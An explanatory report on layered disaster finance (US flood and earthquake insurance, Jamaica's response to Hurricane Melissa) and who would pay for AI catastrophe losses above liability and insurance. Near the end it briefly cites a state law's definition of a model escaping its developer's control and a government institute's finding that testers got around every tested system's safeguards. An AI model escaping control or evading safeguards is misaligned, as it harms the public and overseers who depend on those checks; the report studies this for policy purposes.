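# Layered risk financing for AI incidents: who pays when prevention, liability and insurance run out

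## Layers of loss and the money that is missing at the top

Layered risk financing divides a possible loss into bands and assigns each band to a different payer. A household or firm keeps the small losses, and an insurer covers larger ones. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, covers part of the losses that would ruin the insurer, and a government often covers losses above those layers. Much of the world's finance for floods, earthquakes and terrorism works this way.

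Researchers and insurers now both propose layered cover for losses that artificial intelligence might cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) outlines a tower of cover for catastrophes involving the most capable AI systems. It could include a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, bonds that pass risk to investors, special liability rules and a government promise to pay the excess. Every such tower has an upper limit, and who would bear the losses above it is an open question. Someone may have agreed to pay them, public money may be provided afterwards, or the people who were hurt may bear them.

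### A flooded house and its insurer

Suppose a flood does $330,000 of damage to a house on an American river. The owner has a policy with a $10,000 deductible from the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which the federal disaster agency FEMA manages. By law, the program pays at most $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). The owner therefore pays the first $10,000, which is her *retention*, and the program pays the next $250,000. She also pays the last $70,000, unless she bought extra cover from a private insurer. She pays her own hotel bills during the repairs because the standard policy excludes them.

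The program has the owner's problem on a larger scale, since one hurricane floods thousands of houses in the same night. It pays claims from premiums and reserves, and in January 2017 it made its first large purchase of reinsurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2025), the reinsurers would pay 26% of losses between $4 billion and $8 billion from a single flood. Hurricane Harvey caused more than $9 billion of claims that same year, so the program could claim the full $1.042 billion of reinsurance. FEMA had to find the rest.

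FEMA can borrow from the Treasury only up to a ceiling that Congress sets, which was $30.425 billion in 2017 and still is. According to *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026), FEMA reached the ceiling on September 22, 2017, and on October 26 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that the program could pay claims from hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. Two weeks later FEMA borrowed another $6.1 billion. Congress had never cancelled NFIP debt before, though it had appropriated money to repay some in the early 1980s.

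By then, the flood losses had passed through the owners, the program, the reinsurers and a Treasury loan, and they ended with taxpayers through a vote held after the flood.

### The arithmetic of a layer

A layer has an *attachment point* A, the loss at which payment starts, and an *exhaustion point* E, the loss at which it stops. For a loss L, the layer's payout is

**min(max(L − A, 0), E − A)**

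The inner part is the loss above A, or zero if the loss is below A. The outer part caps the payout at the width of the layer. With A at $4 billion and E at $8 billion, Harvey's $9 billion loss exceeded the attachment point by $5 billion, and the cap reduces that to $4 billion. The reinsurers' 26% share is $1.04 billion, which matches the real contract. They would have paid nothing for a $3 billion flood, $520 million for a $6 billion flood, and the same $1.04 billion for a $40 billion flood.

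Layers usually stack, so that one begins where the last ends. The UK tax authority's manual for insurance has a small example, *GIM8080*, in which an insurer keeps the first £10,000 of a loss and buys four layers of reinsurance above it. Putting three losses through the formula gives these payments:

| Layer | Starts at | Stops at | Loss of £70,000 | Loss of £700,000 | Loss of £1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
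| Retention | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| First | £10,000 | £50,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Second | £50,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Third | £100,000 | £500,000 | £0 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Fourth | £500,000 | £1 million | £0 | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Above the top | £1 million | no limit | £0 | £0 | £300,000 |

The rest of this report is about the bottom row. Under this treaty, that £300,000 falls back on the insurer that bought the cover, which might be unable to pay it.

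To estimate how often a loss will reach a given layer, disaster modellers draw a *loss exceedance curve*, which plots, for every amount of money, the chance that losses in a year will exceed it. The chance falls as the amount rises, and the "1-in-100-year loss" is the amount at which it reaches 1%. A loss that large can happen in any year, though people often take the phrase to mean that it comes once every 100 years. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk* puts the chance of a 1-in-100-year flood at about 1 in 5 over 25 years for a home bought today, and almost 2 in 5 over 50 years for a new bridge.

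The *Methodology* of UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, explains that the area under the whole curve is the average annual loss. Likewise, the area under the curve between A and E is what a layer costs in an average year, before the reinsurer charges for its capital and work. For example, using invented odds, if flood claims have a 2% yearly chance of passing $4 billion and a 1% chance of passing $8 billion, with a straight line between those points, the slice is $4 billion wide and 1.5% high on average. Its area is $60 million a year, and a 26% share of that is $15.6 million.

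Losses above $8 billion have no upper limit. A buyer can pay more to raise the exhaustion point, but some possible losses will always exceed it. If the probability of exceeding a given loss falls slowly as the loss grows, the part above the exhaustion point can make up most of the expected loss.

Somebody has to choose how large a loss to fund. The California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed home insurer, makes that choice openly. Its board keeps enough money for at least the 1-in-350-year loss and, according to Reinsurance News, decided for 2026 to hold no more than the 1-in-500-year loss would require. At the 1-in-350 minimum, the chance of falling short is 0.29% in any year and, if each year is independent, about 8% over thirty years.

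### Three kinds of unpaid loss

Diagrams of disaster finance tend to put everything left over into one box. The World Bank's *Affordable Disaster Risk Insurance through Public-Private Partnerships*, a set of training slides, has blocks for insurers, for the state, for guarantees and donations, and for whatever is "Not financed". The diagram of layered risk from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, also has a single residual, which somebody retains "implicitly or explicitly". But a loss can go unpaid for three different reasons, and more money would solve only one of them, so it is misleading to call the whole residual unfunded.

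**Unallocated loss** is loss that no law, contract or policy assigns to anyone other than the victim. It includes the flooded owner's last $70,000 and most of the damage from the flash floods in the Texas Hill Country. An estimate in Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* put the damage to residential buildings at $1.1 billion and expected the NFIP to cover $135 million, about 12%. Private flood policies may have paid some of the other $965 million, and the owners bore the rest. When an insurer excludes AI losses from its policies, those losses become unallocated unless the policyholder can recover from someone else.

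**Unfunded loss** is loss that someone is bound to pay but lacks the money for, and from here on "unfunded" has only this meaning. California's earthquake insurer is again the clearest case. It had $19.8 billion to pay claims at the end of 2025, including $7.9 billion from reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, according to Artemis' *CEA risk transfer limit grows slightly to $7.912bn*. If an earthquake produced $22 billion of valid claims, each policyholder would get 90 cents on the dollar. The California Earthquake Authority's *Our Financial Strength* uses the same percentage to explain the rule to customers. The insurer would be responsible for the missing $2.2 billion, but policyholders would bear the loss.

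The same shortfall arises with AI when a court orders a company to pay more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the AI insurance researcher Cristian Trout argues that AI developers are judgment-proof "to an extent" and that liability alone will therefore not make them careful enough.

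**Uncompensable loss** is loss that no payment could make good. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against it too. The boundary is less clear for smaller losses. When a court awards damages to the family of someone who died, the money compensates only the survivors.

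A new law or contract can assign unallocated loss to a payer, and capital can fill an unfunded obligation. Only prevention can address uncompensable loss. One event can produce all three problems. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a power grid, some businesses would find that their insurance excluded the attack, others would win judgments that a bankrupt supplier could not pay, and patients might die when hospital generators ran out of fuel. Without other changes, a larger fund would help only the businesses with unpaid judgments.

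### Promises made before, and rescues decided after

A government can pay for losses at the top of a tower in two ways. With a *backstop*, it commits before any event to pay defined losses above the private layers. The United States set one up for terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Trout and colleagues credit it with giving private insurers the confidence to return to that market. With an *ad hoc rescue*, the government decides whether to pay only after the loss has happened.

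In autumn 2017, the National Flood Insurance Program relied on financial support arranged both before and after the disaster. Its right to borrow from the Treasury, up to a ceiling, was in the statute before Hurricane Harvey formed. Cancelling debt required a new act of Congress, which came 34 days after FEMA reached the ceiling.

IMF (1999) separates explicit government liabilities, which a law or contract creates, from implicit ones. It also separates direct liabilities, which are predictable, from contingent ones, which may never come due. In those terms, a backstop is an explicit contingent liability. A rescue that everyone expects but nobody has promised is an implicit contingent liability, and it is easy to leave out of a budget. According to *Managing disaster-related contingent liabilities*, an OECD paper, governments often come under pressure to pay after disasters even when they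 had made no commitment to do so. In nine country studies, the OECD and World Bank found that central governments' help to local governments was often unplanned.

A government can also get more in return for its money if it commits to covering losses before an incident. It can then ask for security standards, disclosure or regular premiums in exchange, as Trout and colleagues suggest for AI. After the incident it has less bargaining power, because it is negotiating with people who have lost their homes or with a company whose collapse would cause others to fail.

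Trout writes that governments cannot credibly commit not to bail out a critical sector, or not to relieve victims. These two kinds of rescue help different people. If a developer with $20 billion in assets and insurance has a system that causes $60 billion of damage, victim relief can pay those harmed up to $40 billion and still let the developer go under. Bailing out the developer keeps its models running for the businesses that depend on them, but may leave the victims no better off.

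Households and businesses that might have bought cover have a reason to prevent less or insure less if they expect victim relief, and so does the company creating the risk if it expects a bailout. Economists call this tendency *charity hazard*.

A government could also rescue firms when no AI incident has occurred, for example by bailing out lenders if the boom in AI investment ended in a crash. That bailout would not compensate anyone for harm caused by an AI system, and it has no bearing on who pays for such harm.

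### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for thinking that AI's worst losses will fall to improvised public money runs as follows:

1. Prevention leaves some chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. Liability and private finance stop at a finite sum.
3. Nobody has committed to pay for losses above that sum.
4. Governments will then improvise payment.

If all four hold, taxpayers already carry the top layer of AI loss, on terms that no one has written down.

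The claim about prevention would be wrong if AI systems were shown to be incapable of causing losses on that scale. It would also fail in practice if safeguards made such losses too unlikely for anyone to hold money against. California's board stops at 1 in 500 for earthquakes, though a much larger loss would be worth considering even if it were much less likely. Several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the claim, because even with a 1% yearly chance of one, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about nine times in ten.

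Every company and insurer has finite assets, so private money must run out at some point. The claim worth testing is that it would run out before covering losses that could plausibly happen and that money could repair. To refute that claim, someone would have to add up the assets of the companies that courts would hold liable, their insurance and any industry pool, and show that the total exceeds those losses. Trout and colleagues give some figures for comparison. They think cover reaching the billions is achievable by 2030 for businesses that use AI agents. As a rule of thumb, they class losses above $50 billion as all but uninsurable in conventional private markets. As an example of an extreme loss, they put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.

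A single statute, contract or guarantee would refute the claim that nobody has committed to pay if it is in force and binds a payer to cover AI losses above the private layers, whether or not it mentions AI. Proposals do not count. Trout has designed a mandatory government program that would indemnify AI developers in return for risk-based fees, but it would refute the claim only if a legislature enacted it, and only for the losses it covered. Whether anyone is bound to pay may also depend on the cause of the loss. For example, a terrorism backstop might cover an attack carried out with AI but not an accident.

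The last premise is a prediction about politics, and the evidence against it would be disasters in which losses far exceeded the available cover and the government, under pressure, still declined to pay. A formal refusal in advance is weaker evidence. The California Insurance Code's *Section 10089.35* (2019) provides that the state has no liability for earthquake claims beyond the authority's own funds. This limits what policyholders could demand in court, but the legislature could still vote to pay under pressure from a million insured households, and only a real shortfall would show whether it would refuse.

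The prediction could also prove only partly true. A government might rescue the developer or the victims, but not both. Or it might improvise a payment that covers, say, a tenth of the victims' losses and leaves them to bear the rest.

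## How disaster finance divides losses, and what it leaves unpaid

When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica had one of the most complete systems of layered disaster finance in the world, with reserves, credit lines, insurance and a catastrophe bond. The layers paid out according to their terms, but together they covered about a twentieth of what the storm cost the country.

### Matching money to frequency

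The Financial Protection Forum's *Risk Layering Explained* sets out the World Bank's method, which starts from the idea that no single source of money suits every disaster. A government first reduces what risks it can. For the rest, it arranges cheap money for small, frequent disasters and more expensive money for rare, severe ones. The usual order is prevention, reserves, contingent credit, and then insurance and catastrophe bonds. Foreign donors may cover losses above these layers or contribute alongside them.

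Prevention comes first because it gives the best return against frequent events. A drain that stops a flood every other year soon earns back its cost, while a sea wall against a once-in-200-year surge costs far more and may never face such a surge. IIASA (2015), a research institute in Austria whose staff developed much of the thinking on risk layers, therefore puts prevention in the lowest layer. Better drains helped protect Old Harbour, a flood-prone Jamaican town, during Hurricane Melissa, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025).

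But cheap prevention, such as using more screws per roofing sheet, can also cut losses in an extreme event, which the diagrams tend to obscure. Bello, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica*, found many zinc-roofed buildings largely undamaged inside the Category 5 hurricane's band of highest winds. They attributed the difference to details such as the number and type of fasteners, the thickness of the metal and the state of repair.

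Reserves suit disasters that come every few years. The government can spend them immediately and pays no interest on them, but it can't use that money to build schools or pay off debt in the meantime. A fund large enough for a once-in-a-century hurricane would probably sit idle for decades.

*Contingent credit* is a loan agreed in advance that a government can draw when a defined event occurs. The World Bank's version is called the Catastrophe Deferred Drawdown Option, or Cat DDO. Contingent credit ties up little money until the government draws on it, so it can cover larger and rarer disasters than a cash fund can. But the government then has to repay the loan from an economy that the disaster has shrunk.

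Insurance moves the loss to an insurer. The Financial Protection Forum's *Risk Transfer For Disasters* recommends it for severe events that happen less than once every 10 to 50 years. It advises against insuring more frequent events because the premium always exceeds the average payout, since it also has to cover the insurer's costs and profit.

Jamaica's newest catastrophe bond shows how large that markup can be. Investors put up the money upfront. If a defined disaster happens, the country receives some or all of it; otherwise the investors get it back with interest. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes $200 million of hurricane cover, issued in May 2026 for four years. Modellers estimate a 3.86% chance each year that a storm will trigger some payment and a 1.08% chance that it will take the whole sum. The average annual payout is 2.48% of the cover, or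 about $5 million. The risk margin, which pays investors for bearing the risk, is 6.75%, or $13.5 million a year. Jamaica pays about $2.70 for each dollar it can expect to get back.

At that markup, a government would do better to save for frequent losses than to insure against them. Suppose a flood costing $10 million comes every five years on average. The average loss is $2 million a year and the premium would be about $5.4 million, so over five years the government would pay $27 million to recover $10 million. Saving cannot replace insurance against a rare hurricane, because setting aside the $13.5 million premium each year would take almost 15 years to reach $200 million, and the hurricane could come in the first year.

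A large country can use taxes from dry provinces to help a flooded one, but a single hurricane can hit most of a small island country such as Jamaica. A *regional risk pool* spreads the loss over several countries. It covers some losses from joint reserves and passes the excess risk to reinsurers and investors. The pool needs less capital than its members would need separately, because one storm seldom hits all of them. The Caribbean pool, CCRIF, has made 82 payouts totaling $483 million since 2007.

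Both the pool and the bond are *parametric*, meaning they pay according to measurements of the event instead of the damage. The 2026 bond divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes. If a storm's track crosses a box while its central pressure is below that box's threshold, the bond pays between 30% and 100% of its value, with more for lower pressure. Payment can be quick because nobody has to inspect the damage first. But a damaging storm may not meet the threshold for payment. After Hurricane Beryl struck as a Category 4 storm in 2024, Jamaica received $26.6 million from CCRIF but nothing from its catastrophe bond.

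### Above the last instrument

IIASA illustrates its layers with floods in Bangladesh, up to the 1-in-100-year flood. Prevention covers the bottom layer and insurance covers the middle one. The top layer consists of rare catastrophes that may need government or international aid and may exceed even that aid. IIASA describes some of these risks as "beyond adaptation".

The phrase covers two situations. In the first, no affordable measure will hold back the water, and people have to move. The IPCC's diagram of layered risk, which builds partly on a 2014 paper by Reinhard Mechler and colleagues, adds "transformational adaptation" for such places, where gradual measures no longer work. In the second, people could rebuild but do not have the money.

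In the standard model, donors at the top cover that shortage, but they have made no commitment to pay. *Risk Transfer For Disasters* shows international assistance as a column beside every layer and fairly labels it "uncertain". Up to 2012, voluntary donations from abroad had averaged only about 3% of direct economic losses in developing countries, with more after widely publicised disasters.

The method also covers less than its diagrams suggest. According to *Risk Layering Explained*, it typically deals with short-term needs, such as emergency response in the weeks when a government would otherwise run out of cash. Taxes, borrowing and outside finance can often meet longer-term needs better. A government can therefore follow the method fully and still leave most of the damage unfunded, as Jamaica's did.

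### What Jamaica's layers paid

Hurricane Melissa crossed western Jamaica on October 28, 2025, killing 45 people and damaging or destroying about 85,000 houses. Two days later, Finance Minister Fayval Williams listed the money the country could draw on, starting with J$5.3 billion in the Contingency Fund and J$1 billion in a disaster reserve (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). The prime minister said Jamaica could access up to US$1.5 billion from savings, credit lines and insurance.

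The pre-arranged layers came to less than half of that. The table uses the list in the World Bank's *Jamaica Secures a Package of US$6.7 Billion over Three Years* (2025), but takes the figure for the pool from CCRIF. The last column compares each sum with the official estimate of the storm's cost, US$12.23 billion.

| Layer | Amount (US$ million) | Must Jamaica repay it? | Share of the storm's cost |
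|---|---|---|---|
| Government reserves | 37 | No, but it was Jamaica's own money | 0.3% |
| Caribbean risk pool (CCRIF) | 91.9 | No | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe bond | 150 | No | 1.2% |
| Credit line from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) | up to 300 | Yes | 2.5% |
| Credit line from the World Bank (Cat DDO) | up to 84 | Yes | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **up to 663** | | **5.4%** |

The pool paid $70.8 million on Jamaica's hurricane policy and $21.1 million on its rainfall policy, both within 14 days. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the storm's central pressure and path against the bond's terms. According to the World Bank (2025), the firm had concluded by November 7 that Jamaica was due the full $150 million. The money arrived on December 1.

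The two credit lines made up more than half of the total, but they only postponed the cost because Jamaica would have to repay them. The reserves were Jamaica's own savings. Only the $242 million from the pool and the bond, equal to 2% of the cost of the storm, was money from others that Jamaica would never have to repay.

The size of the gap depends on which losses are counted. The first estimate, which the World Bank (2025) published three weeks after landfall, covered only physical damage and came to $8.8 billion, or 41% of a year's GDP. The later official assessment included more kinds of loss and came to $12.2 billion, or 56.7% of GDP, which the Planning Institute of Jamaica announced in March 2026 (Our Today, *Total loss and damage from Melissa estimated at US $12.2 billion*, 2026). Bello and colleagues divide this total into about $7.6 billion of damage to assets, $3.9 billion of lost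 production and services, and $0.7 billion of extra costs such as clearing debris. The pre-arranged layers would cover about 9% of the damage to assets alone.

Covering the whole $12.23 billion at the price of Jamaica's 2026 bond would cost about $825 million a year, roughly an eighth of all government revenue. This is a rough estimate, since a higher layer would trigger less often and should cost less per dollar of cover, but Jamaica would also have to find investors for about sixty times as much cover.

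Jamaica's new bond is a third larger than the old one, which is less than the Caribbean Policy Research Institute, a Jamaican think tank, had recommended. Its *Budget Breakdown 2026* (2026) argues that the government had sized its tower for disasters the country had already lived through, and recommends that the next bond be at least half as large again as the old one, or at least $225 million. Melissa had used up the old bond, so Jamaica had no catastrophe bond until the new one arrived in May, a month before the next hurricane season. A layer that pays out in full can't cover a second storm until it is replaced.

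### Who bore the rest

CAPRI puts the government's own costs at J$198 billion over two budget years, or about US$1.24 billion at the exchange rate in the official assessment. Half of that was spending on relief and rebuilding. The other half, which a survey of physical damage would miss, was tax that the government did not collect because businesses had closed and people had lost their jobs.

Of the J$198 billion, about J$101 billion came from the reserves, the pool, the bond and the two credit lines. The government found the other J$97 billion afterwards. It took a J$66 billion emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), planned to raise J$29 billion from new taxes, including those on sweetened drinks, alcohol and cigarettes, and moved J$2 billion from other capital projects. Loans of every kind made up 61% of the total. CAPRI's summary puts the share at nearly three-quarters,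 but its figures do not support that.

The IMF loan was raised after the storm, although some accounts count IMF credit as a layer of Jamaica's tower. A standing arrangement with the IMF had ended shortly before the storm, so Jamaica had to apply again. The board approved US$415 million on January 16, 2026, 80 days after landfall. The IMF's *Request for Purchase Under the Rapid Financing Instrument* (2026) praises Jamaica's layered strategy but calls the resources available for recovery "insufficient". Even with this loan, the IDB's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* (2026) counts only $1.08 billion in financing against the $12.2 billion.

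Parliament also suspended the country's fiscal rules until the end of March 2027. Public debt was on course to rise from 62.4% of GDP to 68.2% within the year. Jamaican taxpayers in the 2030s will therefore bear much of the government's share of the storm's losses.

Bello and colleagues put the private sector's share of the total loss at 80%, or about $9.7 billion, mainly in homes, hotels and shops. IMF staff had expected the public sector to bear about half of the reconstruction costs, based on Hurricane Beryl the year before. The later assessment put the private share of physical damage at 92%.

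Private insurers covered between $1 billion and $4.2 billion, according to the IMF. Subtracting that from the private loss leaves households and firms with between $5.5 billion and $8.7 billion. The insurance estimates are older than the damage assessment, but even the low end of that remainder is more than eight times everything in Jamaica's tower.

Housing damage came to about J$688 billion. The government put J$10 billion, about 1.5% of that amount, into a new programme of one-off grants for families who had lost their roofs in the worst-hit parishes. It lent more than twice as much, J$24.2 billion, to the electricity company to restore the grid. CAPRI calls the loan controversial, but the company is supposed to repay it, and a country without power recovers slowly.

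Many families bought zinc sheets and repaired their own roofs. Bello and colleagues warn that many of these repairs lacked adequate wind protection, so some of the unpaid losses from 2025 may recur in the next hurricane.

On December 1, 2025, five foreign lenders announced a package of up to US$6.7 billion over three years, equal to more than half of the storm's cost. That figure includes the $662 million already in the tower. Another $3.6 billion was finance for the government, mostly loans, that "could be made available", and $2.4 billion was private investment that the lenders hoped to attract. Grants for technical help had reached $12 million. The loans will let Jamaica rebuild sooner, on better terms than commercial lenders would offer, but Jamaicans will still pay for most of the rebuilding.

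So Jamaica only partly fits the prediction that governments improvise payment after a catastrophe. The government did find new money under pressure, and victims received little compared with what they had lost.

### What early money buys

The layers paid Jamaica little, but the economists Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon give a general reason for arranging such finance in their book *Dull Disasters?* (2016). Governments and aid agencies usually wait for a disaster, argue about how bad it is and then start asking for money. Clarke and Dercon want them to settle beforehand who will get help, where the money will come from and what evidence will be required to release it, so that the response becomes routine.

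Jamaica's timetable supports their argument about speed. The pool paid in two weeks and the bond in five, while the IMF loan took more than eleven, which is fast for international lending. Money that arrives in the first two weeks can pay for food, shelter and medicine, but a larger sum in January would come too late for those needs. An early payment also means the government does not have to negotiate a loan during the emergency.

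The evidence on debt is more mixed. ReliefWeb's *When the Storm Hits, Cash is not a Constraint*, a World Bank article, cites research that government debt in small states rises by about 6% of GDP in the three years after a major disaster. It also says Jamaica's pre-arranged money let it avoid "immediate post-disaster borrowing". That is true of the first weeks if we exclude the credit lines, which are also borrowing. Over the full budget year, Jamaica's debt was set to rise by 5.8 percentage points of GDP, close to what the average small state adds in the three years after a disaster.

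That comparison is a little unfair to Jamaica. Melissa did damage equal to more than half of Jamaica's annual GDP, which few disasters come near. Part of the rise also reflects a smaller economy. Jamaica had cut its debt from 147% of GDP in 2012, which left it room to borrow, and this may have helped the country as much as the layers did. Moody's, the credit rating agency, raised Jamaica's rating on December 19, less than eight weeks after the hurricane, and cited better disaster risk management as one reason.

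Arranging the money early did not raise the payout above the amount set in the contracts. The title of the World Bank's article is right about cash for the emergency, but a shortage of cash did constrain rebuilding.

### Countries that skip a layer

Many governments do not follow the textbook order. Patel and Eleftheriades argue in *Why can't every country pay for disasters like Jamaica?* that these governments often have good reasons.

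Grenada reverses the usual order, using outside money before its own savings. After Hurricane Beryl, it drew a $20 million credit line from the World Bank and received $44 million from CCRIF, but left its own contingency fund untouched. Its regulations allow it to spend the fund only when costs exceed what lenders and insurers provide. Grenada treats its savings as protection in case outside money fails to arrive, which is a sensible worry for a small island. The textbook objection is that this wastes expensive money on losses that savings should cover.

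Malawi has not yet put its domestic contingency funds into operation. Donors subsidise its insurance premiums, and it gets contingent finance from the World Bank on very generous terms. For countries that qualify for the Bank's cheapest lending, each dollar held in a Cat DDO unlocks three more. Given these terms, few finance ministers would start with a reserve, which might have to come out of a tight budget with many other claims on it.

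Kenya's disaster finance has not matched its losses. Drought costs the country an estimated 8% of GDP every five years and floods 5.5% every seven, or about 1.6% and 0.8% of GDP a year. Yet between 2016 and 2021, 92% of disaster finance in Kenya went to drought and less than 3% to floods. Patel and Eleftheriades trace this partly to the interests of foreign partners, including the British government and the World Bank, which had spent almost a decade helping to build a drought fund. Floods killed more than 200 people in Kenya between October 2023 and May 2024.

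Patel and Eleftheriades argue persuasively that governments should not all layer their financing in the same way. Their examples also show how much a country's layers depend on what outsiders offer. Grenada and Malawi depart from the textbook over which money to spend first, and Kenya over which hazard to fund, but these differences are all in the lower and middle layers. None of the three countries has found anyone obliged to pay for losses above those layers, so the argument does not close the gap at the top.

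### Unallocated or unfunded

No one was obliged to pay for most of Jamaica's unpaid loss. The pool and the bond paid everything their contracts required, and the lenders made their credit available. Households and businesses were left with between $5.5 billion and $8.7 billion because no law or contract assigned it to anyone else. The damage to forests, mangroves and reefs was also uninsured. The assessment values that damage at about $1.3 billion, including the services they would have provided.

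The unfunded part was roughly a tenth the size of the unallocated loss. The government's pre-arranged money fell about J$97 billion (US$0.6 billion) short of what it needed for expenses such as reopening schools, clearing roads and paying salaries, and it then closed the gap with loans and taxes. The comparison is approximate because the government's figure includes lost tax revenue.

A Jamaican family that lost its roof had no claim it could take to court for the cost of a new one, and the grants that followed came to a small fraction of the damage. The loss was therefore not an unfunded government obligation, though plenty of Jamaicans may have felt that a government always owes its people help after a catastrophe. A larger disaster fund would not have given the family a claim, but compulsory home insurance or a legal right to compensation could have.

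AI losses may divide differently from hurricane losses because people harmed by an AI system may have someone to sue, either the company that built it or the business that used it. More of the unpaid loss could therefore be unfunded.

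## Prevention of AI catastrophes and the risk it leaves

An AI developer can change the hazard itself, whereas Jamaica could fasten its roofs better but could not stop the hurricane. The developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, block some requests, limit access or decide not to release the model. The case for prevention is therefore stronger for AI than for storms, and it extends to the rarest losses, which disaster finance usually leaves to insurers and donors.

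### Why prevention comes first

Insurance cannot compensate for some losses, such as human extinction. A government therefore cannot choose between preventing and insuring against them by comparing prices, as it could with a sea wall and a policy that pays for rebuilding after a flood. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

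Once a loss is more than a company can pay, the threat of damages gives it no reason to avoid a larger loss, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

Even a company that could pay in full for the harm it caused would tend to spend too little on safety research, because its rivals can use much of what it learns. A strong supporter of liability law, writing for the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, concedes that liability alone does not solve this problem.

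These arguments do not establish how much prevention is justified. If a catastrophe could kill everyone, almost any precaution can seem worthwhile, even a ban on useful systems that have only a tiny chance of causing one. Legislators have asked for far weaker precautions.

### What the law requires of developers

Most work on governing AI is about prevention. The 2026 paper *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a field dominated by risk assessments, safeguards and audits, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example.

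New York's law is typical of American AI laws. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

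A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to release a model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Each company writes its own framework and faces a penalty for breaking it, which gives it some reason to promise little. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. An amendment cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

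California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has the same revenue threshold and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a company followed its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could still pass.

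Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

None of these laws appears to make developers set money aside for people their models harm. New York charges large developers a fee, but the money funds the office that supervises them. California's law has no such fee, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Davis Wright Tremaine lists audits, whistleblower reporting and a bar on local AI rules as the most notable additions in Illinois, and none of these concerns insurance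 or reserves. American nuclear operators, by contrast, must carry liability insurance.

### What safeguards leave

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, though some newer models required far more effort.

Trout and colleagues report that published tests show models becoming more accurate and less prone to harmful answers. But they also report that the models' abilities are growing faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents appear to be getting worse. In 2022 a typical failure was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but by 2025 there were wrongful-death suits. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. A safeguard failure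 on such a model could do much more damage than the same failure on an older chatbot.

One failure could also affect many businesses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

Developers do not always take the precautions they know about. Trout cites news reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% thought safety research should have higher priority. Both suggest that developers could do more to prevent a catastrophe, though neither measures how likely one is.

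Prevention mainly reduces how often losses happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that safeguards stop nine out of ten such events. The yearly chance falls to 0.1%, and the average annual loss falls from $1 billion to $100 million, but an event that gets through still does $100 billion of damage. Some measures, such as a quick way to shut a model down, could reduce that amount too.

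The premise that prevention leaves some chance of catastrophe therefore looks sound, at least while tests keep finding ways around the safeguards.

### When insurers reduce harm

Financing the risk could also improve prevention. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect its customers, refuse reckless ones and charge careless ones more. Scholars call this *regulation by insurance*. It reduces harm overall only if it outweighs *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

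In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) explains when that is likely to happen. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up but completed the research before joining it, according to the paper's disclosure.

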